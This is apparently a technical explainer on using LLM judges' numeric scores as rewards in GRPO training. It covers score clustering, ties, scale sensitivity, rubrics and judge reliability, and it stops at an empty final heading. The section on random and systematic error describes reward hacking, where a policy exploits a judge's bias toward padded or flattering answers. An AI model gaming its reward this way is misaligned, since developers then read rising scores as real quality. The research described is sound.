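# Numeric scores from language model judges as reinforcement learning rewards

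## From a judge's score to a policy update

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, each response receives a number, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. A short program can supply the number for a maths problem with a known answer, but it cannot judge whether a condolence letter is tactful. For tasks like that, developers often prompt a second language model, called an LLM judge (or an "auto-rater" or "grader" in some papers), to rate each response, typically from 1 to 10. The model in training is called the policy, and the number a response receives is its reward.

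The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), which compared chatbots rather than training them. Its questions were mostly open-ended and had no reference answers, which made a rule-based grader extremely hard to write. Metrics that measure similarity to a reference text did not work either. OpenAI's GPT-4, prompted as a judge, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

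That figure applies to judgments of which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning more often uses a pointwise score, which the judge gives to one response on its own. Zheng and colleagues were less confident in pointwise scores, warning that they may miss subtle differences between answers and probably shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

### What goes into the judge and what comes out

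*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) includes a complete scoring prompt. The prompt tells the judge that it is an expert evaluator and gives it the user's request, the response, five requirements and five quality criteria. The requirements are safety, factual accuracy, following instructions, integrity (no leaked personal data, no moralising) and not gaming the score through padding or flattery. The quality criteria are helpfulness, logic, conciseness, clarity and tone. The judge must weigh the criteria together and choose an integer from 1 to 10, but a response that breaks any requirement gets a 1.

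The judge replies with a JSON object, a machine-readable record, containing one key, "rating", and one integer. The reply is fewer than 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). A parser takes the first valid record and discards the rest. The policy therefore receives the judge's assessment of a long answer only as a single integer no greater than 10.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) also has its judge return an integer from 1 to 10 in JSON, but includes depth and creativity among the criteria. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 9, allows only the integer in the reply, and instructs the judge to mark down any text written to solicit a high score. Zheng and colleagues (2023) asked the judge for a short explanation before the rating.

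OpenAI's developer documentation page *Graders* describes a reply format with one field for a decimal number and another for a list of reasoning steps. If the output is not a number, the grade defaults to 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, a formatting error by the grader therefore gives the response the lowest possible score.

### One training step

Most current systems turn these scores into updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. At each step, the training code draws a prompt from its dataset, and the policy samples a group of G responses to it. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per group. Runs with an LLM judge tend to use fewer. Patel and colleagues sampled eight, and a judge-based baseline in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) used four.

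The judge then scores each response in a separate call, which includes the prompt but not the other responses in the group. A batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each needs 512 calls before the policy can be updated. The training code extracts the score from each reply, often rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and uses the result as the reward, r.

A reward on its own is hard to act on. An 8 may be excellent for a difficult prompt and mediocre for an easy one. GRPO therefore converts each reward into an advantage, a number that sets how strongly, and in which direction, the update changes the probability of a response:

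A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the rewards in its group. The older algorithm PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict rewards, and compares each response's reward with the prediction. GRPO compares it with the group's average instead, which saves the memory the second network would use.

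Suppose the judge gives eight responses the scores 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 and 9. The mean is 8. The squared deviations add up to 2, and dividing by eight gives a variance of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The response with a 7 gets an advantage of (7 − 8) / 0.5 = −2, the six responses with an 8 get zero, and the response with a 9 gets +2. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation divides by seven instead, which gives −1.87 and +1.87.) Rescaling the scores to a range from 0 to 1 would not change the advantages, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancel any shift or stretch of the scale.

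The eight judge calls have therefore produced one response to encourage, one to discourage and six that provide no learning signal. Such groups are realistic because judges' scores tend to cluster. The small standard deviation doubles a one-point gap, and the formula gives the same result whether the 7 and the 9 reflect real differences in quality or noise in two judge calls.

In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a response receives the same advantage. If a response loses its point because of one false sentence, the update lowers the probability of all its sentences.

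The update adjusts the policy's parameters to raise an objective with two parts. For each token, the first part takes the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote the response, and multiplies that ratio by the advantage. The objective therefore grows when tokens with a positive advantage become more likely and tokens with a negative advantage become less likely. With clipping, once the ratio has moved far enough from 1 in the favoured direction, moving it further does not increase the objective. This matters when the policy takes several updates from the same samples. *DeepSeekMath* took only one, so the ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect. Clipping limits only the size of a step, so an advantage with the wrong sign still pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

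The other part is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's token probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually a copy of the policy from before training. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model throughout training. Its weight varies widely between papers. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, and Patel and colleagues used 0.001. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, drops both the penalty and the division by the standard deviation, and reports no over-optimisation or instability from removing the penalty. This is weak evidence about training on judge scores alone, though, because programs could check answers to about four fifths of the prompts in that report's dataset for reasoning models.

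### Checkers, reward models and judges

GRPO accepts any number as a reward, and a judge is one of three common sources. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the other two. One is a rule-based checker, a program that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs unit tests on generated code. It usually returns pass or fail, and it returns the same result every time it checks the same answer. But it needs something to check against, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that such checks do not exist for open-ended questions in medicine and science.

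A trained scalar reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one real number, with no text. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which a person preferred one. The standard loss is −log σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), where R is the model's score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself. The scores are fine-grained, so two responses almost never tie.

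An LLM judge needs no such training. Its criteria are plain text that a developer can rewrite quickly, and it can output an explanation of its verdict if the prompt allows. But it is slower, and it usually outputs one of about ten integers.

*DeepSeekMath* justifies GRPO's comparisons within groups partly by noting that reward models are trained on comparisons between outputs for the same question. That argument does not apply to a judge that rates responses one at a time, because the judge has had no such training and does not compare responses. Papers seldom discuss this mismatch. Asking the judge to compare responses in pairs would remove it but would require more calls.

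### Random and systematic error

A judge's score can be wrong in two ways, which need different remedies. One is random error, which changes when the judge scores the same response again. Language models usually sample their output, so two identical calls can return different ratings. Patel and colleagues describe extreme cases in which the same response could get a 2 on one call and a 10 on another.

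Systematic error is the part of a judge's error that recurs whenever a response has a certain feature. Zheng and colleagues demonstrated it for length. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list items without adding information, and put the reworded items in front of the originals. The new answers were longer but no better. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. These models are long out of date and the test compared pairs of answers, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current judge giving pointwise scores, but the test still illustrates this type of error.

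Averaging several calls to the judge reduces random error but not systematic error. If the judge overrates padded answers, the mean of sixteen ratings is inflated by about as much as a single rating. In training, random error wastes updates by pushing the policy in inconsistent directions, while systematic error pushes it in the same direction at every step. A policy that happens to produce a feature the judge favours is then rewarded for producing more of it. When the judge's scores rise and quality does not, the policy is exploiting the judge, which the literature also calls reward hacking.

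Repeated calls to the judge reveal random error without any outside information, but systematic error shows up only against an independent standard. OpenAI therefore advises developers to compare the model grader's scores with those of human experts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, similarly treats AI feedback as a proxy for human judgement, and identifies how closely it matches that judgement and how its bias affects learning as open questions.

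### Where the method came from

Judge-based training is slightly older than the term "LLM-as-a-judge". In their 2022 work on Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues trained a reward model partly on preferences produced by a language model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues compared AI and human feedback directly. People preferred the summaries from the policy trained on AI feedback to those from the supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human feedback. The difference was not statistically significant.

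In both projects, the policy was trained with a separate reward model that had learned from the language model's judgments. The 2024 conference version of *RLAIF vs. RLHF* also describes a shortcut, direct-RLAIF, which has no reward model. During training, the judge rates each response from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, and rescaled to between −1 and 1. People preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and the resulting dialogue 66% of the time. On the dialogue task, the judge and the starting policy were the same model. Lee and colleagues also gave a practical reason for skipping the reward model. It learns from the early policy's responses and becomes outdated as the policy changes, whereas a general-purpose judge isn't trained on those responses.

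GRPO appeared in February 2024 in *DeepSeekMath*, which applied it to school and competition mathematics with rewards from a trained reward model rather than a prompted judge. The present recipe combines GRPO's group comparison with the judge's score from direct-RLAIF, which was developed separately and used a different learning algorithm with a value network. By 2026, *Rethinking Reward Supervision* was using "standard GRPO" to mean a baseline in which Qwen3-14B, an open model, scores each response from 1 to 10.

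### Where judges supply the reward now

General chat is the simplest case. In *Olmo 3*, about 21,000 of the roughly 105,000 training prompts for the reasoning models are general chat. A judge (Qwen3 32B with its reasoning mode off) scores each response to these prompts from 0 to 1, sometimes using a reference answer. For the models that answer without extended reasoning, the share of chat prompts rises to 29%.

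Judges also score long research reports. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model that searches the web and writes cited answers, which its judge scores against a weighted list of criteria specific to each question. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) similarly scores each criterion with an integer from 0 to 4, averages these scores by importance, and adds smaller rewards for format, citations and tool use. Scoring criteria separately gives the total more possible values than a single rating has. According to *DR Tulu*, it also makes scores more consistent and leaves less room for the judge's biases.

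*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) applies judge rewards to medical and scientific questions, with eight responses per group. A stronger model that was not used in training then grades the finished policies. *Judging the Judges* uses several judges and includes their disagreement in the training signal. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) train on writing and role-play, and argue that no fixed scoring system stays reliable as the policy adapts to it. Much of this research uses small policies. The two in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* have 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, and Patel and colleagues trained models of 4 and 7 billion.

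Companies have also sold the method as a service. OpenAI let customers write grading prompts for reinforcement fine-tuning, but it is now deprecating graders and the fine-tuning workflows they support. Microsoft also lets customers define the grader. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documentation lists the service as generally available for o4-mini and available by invitation for GPT-5.

*AgentTune* (2026) provides an LLM judge for evaluation after training but offers a compact text classifier for use during training, on the grounds that calling an outside provider for every response takes a lot of time for a small gain in signal. This objection is strongest when the judge runs behind someone else's API. Patel and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter judge on the same eight GPUs as the policy, capped its replies at 64 tokens, and completed a GRPO step in about 31 seconds.

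## Why judge scores bunch together and tie

A judge scoring eight responses from 1 to 10 could give each a different score, but judges seldom do. When two responses share a score, the update treats them alike, however different they look to a reader. Ties have separate causes that need different remedies, though the literature often groups them together.

Clustering means a judge returns a few numbers far more often than nearby ones. A ceiling appears when many responses receive the top score, so the scores can't separate good responses from excellent ones. Scale compression means scores rise more slowly than quality, so even a large improvement in a response raises its score only slightly.

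Suppose that eight responses deserve scores of 5.6, 6.2, 6.7, 7.1, 7.4, 7.9, 8.6 and 9.3, but the judge must give whole-number scores. Eight responses make 28 pairs.

| How the judge scores | Scores | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to the nearest whole number | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 9, 9 | 5 |
| Uses only 5, 7 and 9 (clustering) | 5, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 9, 9 | 11 |
| Adds 3 points, up to a limit of 10 (ceiling) | 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 16 |
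| Shrinks every distance from 7 to 40% of its size (compression) | 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 | 11 |

Uniform compression like this does harm only through rounding. If the judge could answer 6.44 and 6.68, dividing by the group's standard deviation would undo the shrinking. The ceiling's effect can't be undone, because six different responses all scored 10.

### The same answers on thirteen scales

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a judge's verdict depends on the numerical range it scores on. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered questions from eight benchmarks, then scored its own answers on thirteen ranges. Some were ordinary (0 to 5, 0 to 10, 0 to 100) and others deliberately odd (0.74 to 1.48, −3.7 to 8.9). Everything else stayed the same. The model had to give one number reflecting correctness, completeness and quality, with no description of what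 any score meant.

To compare the ranges, Kim and colleagues converted every score to a 0–100 scale. They then counted how many scores moved by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0–5 scale, where 10 points equals half a point. Across the six main benchmarks, 14.2% of scores moved that far, and 5.7% moved by more than 20 points. The range from 0.74 to 1.48 was the worst, at 24.0%. Even doubling the range from 0–5 to 0–10 moved 4.8% of scores on a set of mathematics problems and 20.0% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions.

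On a 0 to 5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the maximum score of 5.0 in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0 in 58.5% of them, and on a scale from 3.7 to 4.7, its most common score was 4.6, at 32.9%. On these last two scales, the judge seems to have favoured convenient numbers just below the maximum. A 7.0 on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale converts to only 80 out of 100. As a result, 81.5% of converted scores from that scale, and 59.2% from the 3.7 to 4.7 scale, differed by more than 10 points from the same answers' scores on a 0 to 100 scale.

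Awkward endpoints sometimes have little effect. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge mostly gave 2.04 or 2.00, which are nearly the same after conversion, and only 12.1% of scores changed.

The type of task mattered too. On four benchmarks that Kim and colleagues class as judgement-heavy, including open-ended chat and writing, an average of 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on four benchmarks with checkable answers in mathematics, science and code. But fewer scores moved that far on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts (9.9%), than on the AIME mathematics competition (14.6%). IFEval had the largest share (26.0%), and it is classed as judgement-heavy although its constraints are more explicit than those of a writing task. Without IFEval, the judgement-heavy average would be 17.9%.

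Kim and colleagues also compared 17 judges on science and mathematics questions with known answers, using just two ranges, 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points between the two ranges was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4, 22.7% for GPT-5-mini and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models were usually steadier, but Qwen3-8B (15.7%) was steadier than Qwen3-32B (21.0%).

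Unstable scores can still rank answers sensibly. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, changed 88.0% of its scores, but it still scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. GPT-5-mini did so 91.3% of the time.

Adding one instruction to the prompt removed much of the instability. When GPT-5-mini was told to give the maximum to a fully correct, perfect answer and the minimum to a completely incorrect one, the share of mathematics scores that moved on the 6.2 to 7.2 range fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. For code it fell from 93.7% to 28.6%. On Arena-Hard it fell less, from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is harder to say when a chat answer is perfect. Listing the permitted scores (6.2, 6.3 and so on) helped less than the instruction did, and 25.4% of the mathematics scores still moved.

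### How much of this matters in training

A change of scale matters less than the headline figures suggest, because GRPO's normalisation within each group cancels any uniform shift or stretch. Lowering every score in a group by ten points, for example, changes no advantages. A change of scale matters when it reorders the responses to one prompt, creates or breaks a tie, or alters the relative spacing of the scores. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 and scores of 1, 2 and 10 have the same order and no ties, but the middle response gets an advantage of zero in the first group and a negative one in the second.

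Kim and colleagues do not measure these effects among responses to the same prompt. Their nearest evidence compares the average scores of eight models that answered the same questions. On both benchmarks, the models ranked in the same order on all six score ranges, even where the averages fell by nearly ten points. This is reassuring for comparing models, but GRPO depends on the scores of individual answers, and many of those can change order without changing the order of averages over 500 answers. The study also lacks a repeat run on an unchanged scale, so some of the movement could be ordinary variation between calls, although a temperature of 0 should have kept that small.

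Scores near the top of the scale also need careful interpretation, because GPT-5-mini was grading its own answers and most of them were probably good. When it graded Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the Arena-Hard prompts on the same 0 to 5 scale, they averaged 42.3 out of 100, compared with 96.4 for its own. So the judge does use the lower part of the scale for weaker answers, though a bias towards its own writing could account for some of the gap.

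Answer quality explains only part of why so many scores reach the maximum, because the share changes with the scale and the language of the instructions even when the answers stay the same. The same 2,284 answers received the maximum 82.1% of the time on a scale from 1 to 2, and 25.6% of the time on a scale from 0.74 to 8.74. On a scale from 0.74 to 1.48, the same English answers received the maximum in 33.9% of evaluations when the judge's instructions were in English and 14.3% when they were in Chinese. The 0.74 to 8.74 scale isn't necessarily better for training, though, because a judge that spreads equally good answers over 8.5, 8.7 and 8.74 breaks the ties without adding any information about the answers.

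As a rough calculation, suppose each of the eight responses in a group independently has a 78.9% chance of scoring 5.0. Then 62% of pairs would tie at 5.0, and in 15% of groups all eight responses would score 5.0, leaving nothing to learn from. Real prompts vary in difficulty, which raises both figures, because easy prompts add many more such groups than hard prompts remove.

The instruction about the maximum made scores consistent across scales largely by moving good answers to the top of the range. On the 6.2 to 7.2 scale, 95.4% of the mathematics answers received the maximum under that instruction, compared with 72.4% when the prompt only listed the permitted scores. That is an improvement for someone who publishes benchmark results, but it may well be a step backwards for someone who needs score differences within a group.

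### Compression measured against human raters

Kim and colleagues had answer keys for some benchmarks but no human ratings, so they could not check whether a judge's score differences are as large as the differences people see. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) makes that comparison. Its most detailed results are for 258 essays by learners of English. Two people rated each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. Three low-priced LLM judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, rated the same traits, as did two configurations of Jev, a commercial classifier that returns a probability for each possible rating and writes no text.

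Rao and Callison-Burch fitted a straight line that predicts the judge's level from the human label. The slopes ranged from 0.29 to 0.44, where a slope of 1 would mean that the judge's level rises by one whenever the human label does. With a slope of 0.4, an essay has to improve by two and a half human levels before the judge's level rises by one.

The same calculation with one human rater against the other gave a slope of 0.50, close to the judges' slope, but the two are not directly comparable. Random disagreement between two raters pulls the slope below 1 even if neither compresses the scale, and the judges had an easier target, the average of both ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore say that comparing the judges with the 0.50 figure understates the judges' compression.

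No judge put more than 4.2% of its ratings at level 4 or 5, the top of the scale, compared with 36.3% of the human labels. Part of that gap comes from rounding, because the study averaged the human ratings and rounded halves up, so a 3 and a 4 became a 4. But 25.4% of the individual human ratings were still at level 4 or 5.

Much of the judges' disagreement with people came from rating about one level lower, not from compression. Adding one level to every rating raised the share on which Jev exactly matched the human label from 13.4% to 50.4%, close to the 51.4% that human raters achieved. Group normalisation removes a constant offset like this automatically. Jev also preserved rank order well, as its ratings correlated with the average human rating (0.481) about as strongly as one human rater's did with the other's (0.483).

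Those correlations, however, cover essays of widely varying quality. Eight responses from one policy to the same prompt are likely to be more alike, and if they are, a shallow slope and whole-number scores make them hard to distinguish. In Kim and colleagues' data, Llama-3.1-8B's average scores for correct and incorrect answers differed by only 11.2 points out of 100, or about half a point on the 0 to 5 scale. The gap for GPT-OSS-120B was 82.9 points.

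Compression seems avoidable. Perplexity's Decider, a classifier of the same type as Jev, put 10.7% of the essay ratings at the top two levels, and one configuration matched the human labels 51.0% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch could not explain why it did so much better. They suspect that the other judges lacked unwritten conventions that guided the human raters, but they inferred those conventions from the judges' errors and have not tested the idea.

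*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at the ends of the scale in clinical scoring. In a clock-drawing test, an older person draws a clock showing 11:10, and a rater scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The study gave GPT-5 and other models 597 drawings, about 100 at each level, so an accurate rater would have used all six levels about equally.

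GPT-5 pulled scores inwards from both ends of the scale. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. It also gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, so its choice between 4 and 5 was worse than uninformative. A compressed scale that keeps scores in order loses some distinctions to rounding, but GPT-5 also lost the order at the top of the scale.

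Some errors towards the middle of the scale are inevitable, because a drawing that deserves a 5 can only be mis-scored downwards. But an image model that Zhang and colleagues had trained for the task had the same limit and made fewer of these errors (25.6% of drawings, against 34.0% for GPT-5). Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five per level, raised the share of the best drawings that received a 5 from 22% to 52%. The share of the worst drawings that received the lowest score rose less, from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical vocabulary from the prompt, in case it was making GPT-5 cautious, reduced the share for the best drawings to 5%.

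Zhang and colleagues speculate that models may have learned to avoid extreme ratings from human feedback. Their task also involved pictures, so their percentages are weak evidence about text. They are still useful to compare with the results of Kim and colleagues, in which an OpenAI model gave the top score on a 0 to 5 scale to almost four fifths of everything it scored. On Zhang and colleagues' 0 to 5 scale, it gave a lower score to almost four fifths of the cases that deserved the top one. The two studies scored different material, and only the clock prompt described each level. A developer therefore cannot assume that a judge generally scores too high or avoids extreme scores, and has to check its scores on the policy's own responses.

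### Whether a wider scale helps

Asking for a score out of 100 may not reduce rounding, because the judge may not use the extra scores. When Kim and colleagues widened a range from 0.74–8.74 to 0.74–15.74, the share of answers at the most common value rose from 25.6% to 42.0%.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested which scale brings judges' scores closest to people's. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the 0 to 5 scale and lowest on the 0 to 10 scale, which is close to the one that most judge-based training uses. The best scale varied by benchmark.

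The results count against the assumption that a wider scale is automatically better, but they do not establish that training should use 0 to 5. The study's measure of agreement penalises a judge that is consistently one point too generous, an error that group normalisation would remove. All raters could also use fractions on every scale, so the study compares the range of numbers rather than how many steps each scale has. It leaves open which scale gives the most usable differences between responses to the same prompt.

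### Adding up yes/no criteria

The other common remedy is to stop asking for an overall rating. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer to one specific question, the judge says yes or no to each, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and w_j is its weight. Seven equally weighted criteria allow eight different totals, fewer than a scale from 1 to 10 does. Unequal weights allow more than eight.

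Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this sum with direct scoring in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, with 16 responses per group and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw the question and response and gave a score from 1 to 10. In one rubric version, the code added up yes/no verdicts. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

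The single-score version did best overall. It beat the baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues describe the fixed weighted sum as easier to control but potentially brittle. The single-score reward had as many possible values as the baseline, so the gain did not come from a finer scale.

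A better explanation is that the rubric specified what the judge should look for. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 medical answers that practitioners had approved, made a deliberately worse version of each, and had judges of several sizes score both from 1 to 10. With the rubric in the prompt, every judge gave the better answer the higher score more often, even though the scale was the same. Those pairs were built to differ, and a policy's own responses may be harder to separate. Criteria written for each question also worked better than four generic criteria applied to every question, such as being concise and free of errors.

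The rubrics also contained information that the baseline lacked, because a stronger model wrote them with access to a reference answer. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, the policy reached 23.9% with direct scoring, 31.7% with scoring against the reference answer, 32.0% with rubrics written without the reference answer, and 35.9% with rubrics written with it. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics itself, without reference answers, the policy still reached 32.7%. So a good part of the benefit seems to come from writing down specific criteria before scoring, even without a stronger model or a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench results using rubrics, which may favour policies trained on rubrics, but the multiple-choice gain does not have this problem.

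Sums of yes/no verdicts can also tie. With Gunjal and colleagues' weights, an essential criterion counts 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3, so a response that meets only the essential criterion ties with one that meets only the other two. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, address this with a method from educational testing. They treat the criteria as exam questions that differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong from weak responses. The reward is the level of quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts. In one test, this method separated 83.3% of the pairs of responses that met the same number of medical criteria, and 39.3% of such pairs in science. Qwen3.5-4B trained on this reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than when trained on the plain sum. Each condition had a single training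 run, so a difference of that size is only suggestive.

A more basic problem is that many criteria do not distinguish between the responses at all. *RuACT* (2026) reports that while Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions, every response in the group failed the criterion in 25.19% of cases and every response passed it in 35.69%. Fewer than two fifths of the criteria therefore contributed any difference. Changing the weights cannot help, because a criterion that gives every response the same score adds the same amount to each total, whatever its weight. When responses tie on a whole rubric, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) finds that it is almost always because every response meets every criterion, and hardly ever because every response fails.

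Rubrics can still separate answers that the existing reward scores equally. *ARBOR* (2026) adds rubric scores to the training of search agents whose original reward depended only on the final answer. The rubric scores created some difference in reward within 32% to 42% of the groups that had tied under the original reward. Most of the benefit came in groups where every answer was wrong, because the rubric could give a more promising search a higher score.

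A difference in reward is only useful if it reflects a difference in quality, which *RuACT* tests directly. A separate judge, scoring on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, found differences in quality in 71% of the criteria that all responses had passed. The training method therefore splits such criteria into narrower ones and keeps those on which the current responses differ. This raised the reward's coverage, a measure of how often it distinguishes between responses, from 65.92% to 88.85%, but raised its agreement with an independent judge of quality only from 57.74% to 60.77%. Shuffling the narrower criteria raised coverage further, to 90.44%, but lowered agreement to 53.62%, below the original 57.74%.

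## How far scores change with repetition and wording, and how well they are calibrated

When a judge gives one response a 7 and another an 8, the difference may come from the responses or from the judge. The simplest way to find out is to ask for the scores again, and another is to reword the judge's prompt without changing its meaning. Neither test shows whether the scores are right, so researchers also measure calibration, which is how well the scores agree with an outside standard.

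### Scoring the same responses sixteen times

Patel and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of chat prompts, and had a 7-billion-parameter model write eight responses to each. A 30-billion-parameter judge from the Qwen3 family scored every response 16 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The judge ran at temperature 1, so it sampled each token according to its own probabilities instead of always taking the most probable token, as it would at temperature 0.

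Patel and colleagues summarised the results with Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings of the same items agree. Each round of scoring ranks the responses, and each response's ranks are added up over all rounds. W is the spread of these totals divided by the largest spread possible. It is 1 if every round produces the same order and near 0 if the orders are unrelated, because each response's high and low ranks then average out.

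Here is a small example with four responses and three rounds, where rank 4 is the best.

| Response | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 (rank 1) | 4 (rank 1) | 5 (rank 1) | 3 |
| B | 6 (rank 2) | 7 (rank 2) | 9 (rank 4) | 8 |
| C | 7 (rank 3) | 8 (rank 3) | 6 (rank 2) | 8 |
| D | 9 (rank 4) | 9 (rank 4) | 8 (rank 3) | 11 |

The totals average 7.5, and their squared distances from 7.5 add up to 33. If all three rounds had agreed, the totals would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the squared distances would have added up to 45. W is therefore 33 / 45, or 0.73. Response D has the highest total, but a training step that happened to use round 3 would reward B most.

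In the real measurement, the median W was 0.614, and a long tail of prompts had much lower values. This median isn't directly comparable with the 0.73 in the example because W depends on the number of rounds, and random rankings over N rounds give an average W of 1/N. The average rank correlation between two rounds, (N·W − 1) / (N − 1), avoids this problem. It is 0.60 in the example and about 0.59 for the median prompt, ignoring ties. Patel and colleagues do not explain how they handled ties. Training normally uses a single round, so the ranking of eight responses it relies on is about as dependable as one column of the table.

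The highest standard deviation among the 16 scores of a single response was about 4.5 points. This is practically the maximum for a scale from 1 to 10, which occurs when half the scores are 1 and half are 10. The rule that any broken requirement earns a 1 may be partly responsible, because a judge that detects a violation on only some calls will give a 1 on those calls and an ordinary score on the others.

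The judge also could not reason before scoring, because its reply had to begin with the rating. The 0.614 is therefore evidence about a judge that answers immediately. A judge that reasons first might do better, and Patel and colleagues suggest such judges for future work.

They also conjecture that stable training needs a judge with a W of at least 0.9, but they did not compare training runs whose judges differed in W. A low W shows that the order in any one round is partly luck, and GRPO still trains on that order. A low W doesn't prove that the judge is bad, though, because even an excellent judge will order eight equally good responses differently each time.

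### Why reliability within a group is lower than it looks

Patel and colleagues found that the judge's average score depended mainly on the prompt, and less on which of the eight responses it was scoring. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the large differences between prompts and leaves the small differences between responses to the same prompt. Many published reliability figures combine both kinds of difference, so they overstate how reliable judges are in training.

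*CyclicJudge* (2026) breaks down the variance of judges' scores for five models' answers to MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. For a Qwen model, differences between its answers to the same question contributed a variance of 0.27, and the unexplained remainder was 1.49. On those figures, only about 15% of the variation in scores within a group of answers to the same question would reflect the answers themselves. For the Gemini and Claude models, the estimated contribution of the answers was zero. The remainder probably includes more than random error, such as one judge's particular dislike of one question, which would cancel within a group. The true share may therefore be higher than 15%, but it is unlikely to be large when a strong model answers the same question several times.

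*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) collected 50 scores per response from each of two small OpenAI judges at temperature 1. The responses came in pairs, both of them good, with averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Scores for the same response typically had a standard deviation of 0.60 points, while the average gap between the two responses in a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If the errors were normally distributed and the judge could use decimals, scoring each response once would correctly order a pair with a 0.36-point gap only about two times in three.

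Other judges' scores vary similarly between runs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) drew ten scores per response from 12 judges at temperature 0.7. The steadiest judges gave a response its most common score 70–80% of the time, and the least steady did so 40–50% of the time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench gave the same verdict in all three runs 61.3% of the time.

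Lowering the temperature removes much of this variation. When Yagubyan asked the judges which of two responses was better, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from its majority verdict at temperature 1, but only 2.8% at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1-mini the share fell less, from 13.9% to 7.9%, probably because of small numerical differences in how the provider's servers process requests.

A repeatable score is not necessarily more accurate. A judge that assigns nearly equal probability to 6 and 8 may output 8 every time at temperature 0, and a trivial change to the response could change the score to 6. The policy generates new responses at every training step, so these errors can still act as noise even though repeating any single call would not reveal them.

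### Reordering the rubric and relabelling the scores

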